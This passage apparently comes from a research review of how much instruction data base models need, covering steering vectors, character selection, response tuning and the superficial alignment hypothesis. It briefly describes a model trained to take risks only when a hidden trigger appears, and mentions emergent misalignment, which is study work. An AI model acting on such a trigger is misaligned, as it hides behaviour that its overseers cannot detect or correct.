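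Some evidence from other abilities supports the idea of a single general change. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on narrow data with an unstated common theme. In one dataset, the model had to consistently choose either the safer or the riskier of two options, without being told which was which. Afterwards it could describe its attitude to risk, though it had never been trained to do so.

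Wang and colleagues then trained a LoRA adapter in a single layer and examined what it added to the model's internal states for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated description of the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions pointed along almost the same line for nearly all 40 tokens. The adapter had in effect learned a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the internal states, rather than a change tied to the training task. A steering vector trained directly generalised at least as well as the full adapter on every task but one.

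The exception was a model meant to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It didn't learn to report the trigger, but a fixed vector, always added at the same position, still produced risky choices with the trigger and safe ones without it. The same change can therefore have different effects on different inputs, because the rest of the network still responds to the input. Similarly, a fixed change that makes a model more likely to answer could produce a recipe for one request and a biography for another.

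Separate training runs on two of the other tasks, disguised functions and cities, produced quite different vectors with similar effects. If the same is true of answering requests, many small changes may produce it, which would make it easier for training on different datasets to produce one. But none of these tasks tests instruction following, and Wang and colleagues don't measure whether a general solution requires a smaller change to the model than a narrow one. A closer test would be to train an adapter on poems, extract the vector it adds, and apply that vector to the untuned model when it receives ordinary requests.

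Steering vectors also have limits. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning on maths for most combinations of model and dataset, including some with base models. They fell noticeably short on others, such as Llama-3.1-8B tested on GSM8K, and LoRA closed the gap. The paper takes the successes as evidence that the models already had the ability to solve the problems, but this depends on its working assumption that a vector can only amplify abilities a model already has. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of steering methods, describes vectors that are computed from a few worked examples and make a model perform a particular task. General instruction following is broader because the task changes with every request.

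### Training as the choice of a character

The general change might also be a change in which character the model writes as. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns in pretraining to imitate the many kinds of people and characters in its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. On this view, training on an example with input x and output y makes the model write more like a character who would say y in reply to x.

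One way to express this is as a mixture of possible writers:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} p(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, k)$$

Here p(k | x) is the weight the model gives to k, a kind of writer, given x. Suppose the writer who answers requests has a weight of 1%, and a training response is 50 times as probable from this writer as from the others. By Bayes' rule, one such response raises the weight to about 34%, and a second to about 96%. Fine-tuning doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows how a few texts could shift a model towards a writer it can already imitate.

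The idea fits many of the results on instruction following. Someone who supplies a poem on request would probably supply a recipe too. A journalist writes the second half of a newspaper article without answering anyone, whereas an ending written by a chat model sounds like an assistant. A list of chess moves gives little evidence of a character who helps people. The character can't depend much on the word "assistant" in the template, though, since response tuning worked nearly as well with the letters A and B.

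This flexibility is also a weakness, because the account gives no advance reason to expect training to favour the more helpful writer. A poet who answers everything in verse would explain the poetry data just as well. Marks and colleagues report no experiments on response tuning or on training a base model on one domain, and they are unsure how completely their model describes AI assistants.

The evidence from Marks and colleagues mostly concerns character traits and surprising generalisation. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. They also cite emergent misalignment, but this evidence needs careful interpretation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly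 sensitive to minor features of the data, and that an apparently rapid recovery from it was largely due to differences in response length.

Studies of models' internal states somewhat support the claim that these characters come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors for four character traits, taken from early pretraining checkpoints, could still steer the fully tuned OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The model therefore kept these directions through its later training, but this doesn't show that the training worked by adjusting them. A character trait is also different from a readiness to answer requests.

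One could test the idea on instruction following itself by shuffling the titles in the poetry dataset, so that each request is paired with a poem written for a different title. The outputs would stay the same, but their writer would now be someone who ignores the request. If training selects a character, the new model should answer general requests much less well than the original poetry-tuned model. If training mainly makes the model more likely to write complete texts that end, shuffling should make little difference.

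## How much explicit instruction data is needed

If a small change is enough to make a base model answer requests, developers may need hardly any instruction data. There is good evidence that a model can answer without any instruction-response pairs, mixed evidence that a few pairs are enough to match a model tuned on 1,000, and poor evidence that a few are enough to build a strong assistant.

### Three claims about how little is enough

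There is good evidence that a model can answer instructions without training on any instruction-response pairs. Human evaluators accepted 97% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers after An and colleagues trained it on Alpaca's responses alone. Llama-2-7B gave rough answers with the three hand-written rules and no training. This evidence only covers whether a model answers. Response-tuned models miss more stated requirements than instruction-tuned models and usually refuse fewer unsafe requests.

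The second claim is about matching a model tuned on about 1,000 pairs, which Hewitt and colleagues use as the comparison for their win rates. Response tuning comes close without any pairs, but its win rate is about 43% with both base models, below the 50% that would mean parity. Narrow training uses between 374 and 1,000 pairs and does much worse. A direct test would compare a model tuned on 50 or 200 of LIMA's pairs with one tuned on all of them, but Hewitt and colleagues didn't run one. The claim is close to true for the general quality of answers, but it fails for exact requirements, where scores keep rising well beyond 100 pairs.

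The win rates can't support the third claim, because a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 1,030 examples is a modest baseline. Zhou and colleagues found that people generally preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's, even though LIMA was built on a 65-billion-parameter base model. Hewitt and colleagues observe that larger tuning datasets tend to produce better models. Some of these datasets contain chains of reasoning and other behaviour that researchers think is rare in pretraining text.

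### What leaving out the instructions saves

Response tuning leaves out the instructions during training, but the responses were originally produced to answer instructions. People wrote LIMA's answers in reply to particular prompts, and GPT-4 generated the cleaned Alpaca responses from Alpaca's instructions. Deleting the instructions afterwards saves no work in collecting the data, and response tuning still takes between 1,000 and 52,000 good responses. Training on a single domain removes the need for varied data, but it still takes hundreds of instruction-response pairs.

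Response tuning would bring a real saving if it could use text that wasn't written in reply to a request. The news passages that An and colleagues used come closest, but GPT-4o first rewrote them in an assistant's style. There is also little money to save, since generating all 52,000 Alpaca pairs cost less than $500. Response tuning is more useful for finding out what base models can already do than for cutting costs.

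### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the later tuning, teaches the model which of its many formats to use when interacting with users. A base model can write a forum post, an exam paper or an encyclopedia entry, and on this view tuning teaches it to give a helpful answer instead. They reason that if tuning is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

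Vergara-Browne and colleagues bring together several kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers have adapted base models by training them on few examples, by changing few parameters, or by changing only the prompt or the way the model picks tokens. Each method added very little information to the model.

For example, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. That is about 500 bytes, far too little to hold a French dictionary, so the model must have learned its French in pretraining. Response tuning strengthens this case by showing that the added information need not include which response belongs to which request.

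The corollary is more vulnerable than the hypothesis itself, because it doesn't specify what a small set of examples is enough for.

### Scores that keep rising with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the corollary by tuning base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing amounts of data. They started with 100 examples and continued to 10,000 or until the dataset ran out. Instead of asking a judge which answer was better, they used tests with checkable answers. The scores roughly followed a power law:

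$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are numbers fitted to each model and dataset. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10<sup>1/b</sup>, so a larger b means slower improvement. The table uses the fitted curves for Llama-3-8B. Conifer's instructions contain many explicit constraints, while Dolly's are mostly plain questions.

| Training data | Test | Fitted score, 100 examples | Fitted score, 1,000 examples | Relative gain from ten times the data |
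|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | GSM8K | 36 | 48 | 35% |
| Coding tasks | HumanEval+ | 33 | 36 | 10% |
| Conifer | IFEval | 46 | 56 | 21% |
| Dolly | IFEval | 38 | 43 | 12% |

On IFEval, which checks whether responses meet exact requirements, a model trained on 100 Conifer pairs scores about 10 points lower than one trained on 1,000. The kind of data matters even more than the amount. According to the fitted curves, training on about 200 Conifer pairs gives the same IFEval score as training on all 15,000 Dolly pairs.

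These curves partly support both sides, because scores keep rising but each further gain takes many more examples than the last. The formula can't describe an untuned model, since it gives a score of zero for zero examples. Raghavendra and colleagues also found the trend less regular for instruction following than for maths or coding.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers to see what was improving. The models got most of the format right after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall with more. They conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". However, these results don't cleanly separate style from reasoning. For maths, the number of format errors tracked the total number of mistakes almost as closely as the number of reasoning errors did (r² of 0.93 against 0.98), and each comparison covered only four amounts of training.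 Raghavendra and colleagues also accept that better reasoning could mean the model was making better use of an ability it already had.

One of their comparisons shows that win rates can mislead. They tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24%. The judge evidently favoured a chatty style over a correct answer. On multi-step factual reasoning questions, though, it favoured the more accurate model. AlpacaEval uses another judge and mostly simple requests, so the same distortion may not occur there, but two models with similar win rates could still differ greatly in ability.

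The hypothesis also holds that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy on direct questions about them from 8% to 65%, so fine-tuning can add facts. A copy that had first been trained on multi-step reasoning reached 81%, which they take as evidence that such training helps a model absorb new knowledge. However, that copy started at 32%, so it gained less than the base model. The benefit is clearer on questions that supply the event in the prompt and require a further reasoning step, where the base model rose from 12% to 34% and the other copy from 27% to 71%.

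### Making the hypothesis measurable

Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace much of the dispute to the wording of the hypothesis, which left the terms "knowledge" and "capabilities" unclear. Raghavendra and colleagues took it to imply that performance should level off after training on a few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead build the target score into the definition, because some tasks may need a great deal of information to reach very high scores. A model θ is adaptable to a task T if some program of at most b bits reaches the score δ:

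$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \leq b$$

The hypothesis then becomes that many complex and useful tasks can reach a high score δ with a small program length b. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how high or how small, so they measure the whole trade-off instead of choosing a cutoff. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because a critic can always ask for a higher score and a defender can allow a longer program.

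Much of the dispute may arise because people measure the data in different units. The largest dataset in their experiments, for school maths, takes up about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A critic who says a task needs thousands of examples and a defender who says it needs only a few megabytes could be describing the same dataset.

A short program can also take a lot of data to produce. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, so an adapter can be small even if training it took a full dataset. Program length therefore measures how much information ends up in the adapted model, not how many examples a developer has to collect.

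With their measure, prompting and fine-tuning can be compared on one scale. Prompts do best among the shortest programs, but their gains are modest. Training on a few examples does better at medium lengths, and trained adapters reach the highest scores. Raghavendra and colleagues similarly cite a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues in which instruction tuning on better base models could outperform examples in the prompt. So a good prompt can get a base model to answer, but it doesn't replace tuning when the answers have to be as good as possible.

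Critics of the hypothesis most often make an exception for reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference made by tuning is a matter of style but suggests that reasoning may go deeper. Chen and colleagues (2025) argued the same after retraining only a model's output layer and finding that it did poorly on maths. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the method a poor test, since it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. Other programs did much better, including one of 151 kilobytes that brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on school maths. Much longer programs hardly improved on that, so further gains may need far more information.

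### Tone before content

In *Becoming self-instruct*, an early study of when developers could stop tuning, AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023) separated learning to answer from learning to answer well. They trained a classifier to tell whether a response reads like an answer or like a continuation of the prompt. A model's Instruction Following Score is the share of its responses that read like answers. About half the test prompts were instructions cut off partway, where a good assistant would ask for the rest. The score deliberately ignores the quality of the answers, and AlShikh and colleagues call it a necessary but not sufficient condition for a chat model.

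They then tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the original LLaMA on a dataset of about 410,000 examples. The score levelled off at 0.90 to 0.95 after roughly 8,000 examples. To track content, they asked 100 questions about preferences, such as whether cats or dogs are the better pet, and counted how often the model avoided taking sides. Most of the change in this count came after the first 8,000 examples, once the tone had settled.

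The figure of 8,000 may be compatible with LIMA's 1,000. Hewitt and colleagues trained on LIMA's examples 5 to 20 times, so their models processed about 5,000 to 20,000 examples, counting repeats. A base model may also acquire the tone without training. When AlShikh and colleagues added the closing part of Alpaca's prompt after each instruction, the untuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score rose from 0.34 to 0.75.

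Both measures are crude. GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, scored 0.68, above the 0.62 of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Refusing to choose between cats and dogs is closer to an assistant's habit than to knowledge, although AlShikh and colleagues call this later stage "knowledge-infusion". Their distinction between the stages has held up better. Raghavendra and colleagues found the same order in maths, where models learned the format early and kept getting better at reasoning correctly.

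### When models need many different instructions

A model tuned only on poetry instructions still answers questions about US states. Other experiments seem to contradict this, because their models failed on new instructions until they had trained on hundreds of different ones.

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) reduced instruction following to replacing letters in a string. The instruction is a rule such as "iss → art", the input is a word such as "mississippi", and the correct output is "martissippi". They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples and tested them on rules not seen in training. Models trained on fewer than 300 different rules never succeeded, however many examples of each rule they saw, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with few examples per rule.

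The kinds of rules in the training data mattered as well as the number. In one experiment, the training rules all had a special form, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"). The models learned new rules of the same form but scored zero on less restricted ones. Models trained on a mix of rules with repeated letters, repeated patterns and mirrored patterns could succeed on the less restricted rules if the mix contained enough rules.

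The threshold depends on the setup. On inputs where the text to be replaced could occur up to 20 times, models trained on 500 rules scored 0% if that text had occurred only once in each training input, and 62% if the number of occurrences had varied. These results come from a small model with no pretraining and an artificial task, so the closeness of 1,000 rules to LIMA's 1,000 prompts is probably a coincidence.

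A difference in pretraining accounts for much of the apparent conflict. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch on strings has no instruction-response mapping from pretraining, so it must learn everything from the training data. Llama-2-7B was pretrained on text about US states, and probably on many answers to questions, before it was finetuned on poems.

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model, also needed varied instructions to learn a harder task. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters through the alphabet. If the word to be replaced was absent, it had to return the sentence unchanged. After training on few different instructions, the model got only these unchanged cases right.

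The same base model can therefore answer ordinary questions after narrow training and fail at an unfamiliar procedure after training on too few instructions. AlpacaEval gives partial credit to loose but relevant answers, on subjects that pretraining covered. In the encryption task, one wrong letter makes the output wrong, and pretraining probably did not teach that exact combination of steps. Giving the poetry-tuned models the encryption task and the encryption-tuned models ordinary questions would test whether these differences explain the results.

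*Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, makes the comparison in a setting closer to real use. They fine-tuned the base model Mistral-7B-v0.3 on maths, coding and reasoning problems, then replaced some of these with examples from OpenOrca, a dataset of broader instructions. The table gives scores on IFEval.

| Total training examples | Maths, code and reasoning only | With OpenOrca | Share of OpenOrca |
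|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25.3 | 43.9 | half |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 46.3 | half |
| 60,000 | 22.0 | 46.7 | a third |
| 80,000 | 24.7 | 42.3 | a quarter |

Using four times as much narrow data brought no improvement, but mixing in broader data without increasing the total raised the score by 18 to 25 points. Narrow training may be enough to make a model answer, but more of it doesn't teach the model to meet exact requirements.

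Broader data can help even within a specialty. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B averaged 64.2 on coding tests after training on 20,000 coding examples, and 67.1 when general Alpaca examples replaced 2,000 of them, slightly better than the 66.4 it reached with 75,000 coding examples. When Alpaca examples replaced 5,000 of the 20,000, the average was only 64.5, so a specialist model benefits from only a limited amount of general data.

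### What complex instructions still add

Recent work starts from models that already follow most instructions. In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on instructions whose constraints the model has to work out. For example, a prompt might ask for as many sentences as the solar system has planets. The instructions combine several such constraints, some of which depend on a calculation or on whether a condition holds.

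Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 8,748 examples that included the reasoning needed to identify the constraints. They then used reinforcement learning on another 11,167 examples, rewarding the models for meeting the constraints and for sound reasoning. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B on their own test and five public benchmarks.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
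|---|---|---|---|
| Their own test, all constraints met | 21.4 | 42.0 | 57.6 |
| SysBench (lasting rules in a conversation) | 73.7 | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| MultiChallenge (difficult conversations) | 44.2 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| MedMT (medical conversations) | 41.8 | 51.6 | 55.8 |
| FollowBench (combined constraints) | 71.6 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| ComplexBench (combined constraints) | 82.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |

The largest gain is on the paper's own test, which is expected because its instructions resemble the training data. The public benchmarks are better evidence, and scores on three of them rose by about 10 points after fine-tuning alone. Most of the improvement on those benchmarks came from the worked examples. Reinforcement learning without those examples slightly lowered the MultiChallenge score at all three model sizes.

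Yang and colleagues call the starting models base models, but these models already reasoned step by step before answering and had evidently been post-trained. Fewer than 9,000 further examples still made a clear difference. This is evidence against the claim that a few pairs are enough for a strong assistant, but it also suggests that a modest number of well-chosen examples can achieve a lot.

The training examples contain both instructions and reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. Removing the instructions, as in response tuning, wouldn't show this either, because the reasoning lists the constraints one by one and would still expose the model to most of the instructions' requirements.
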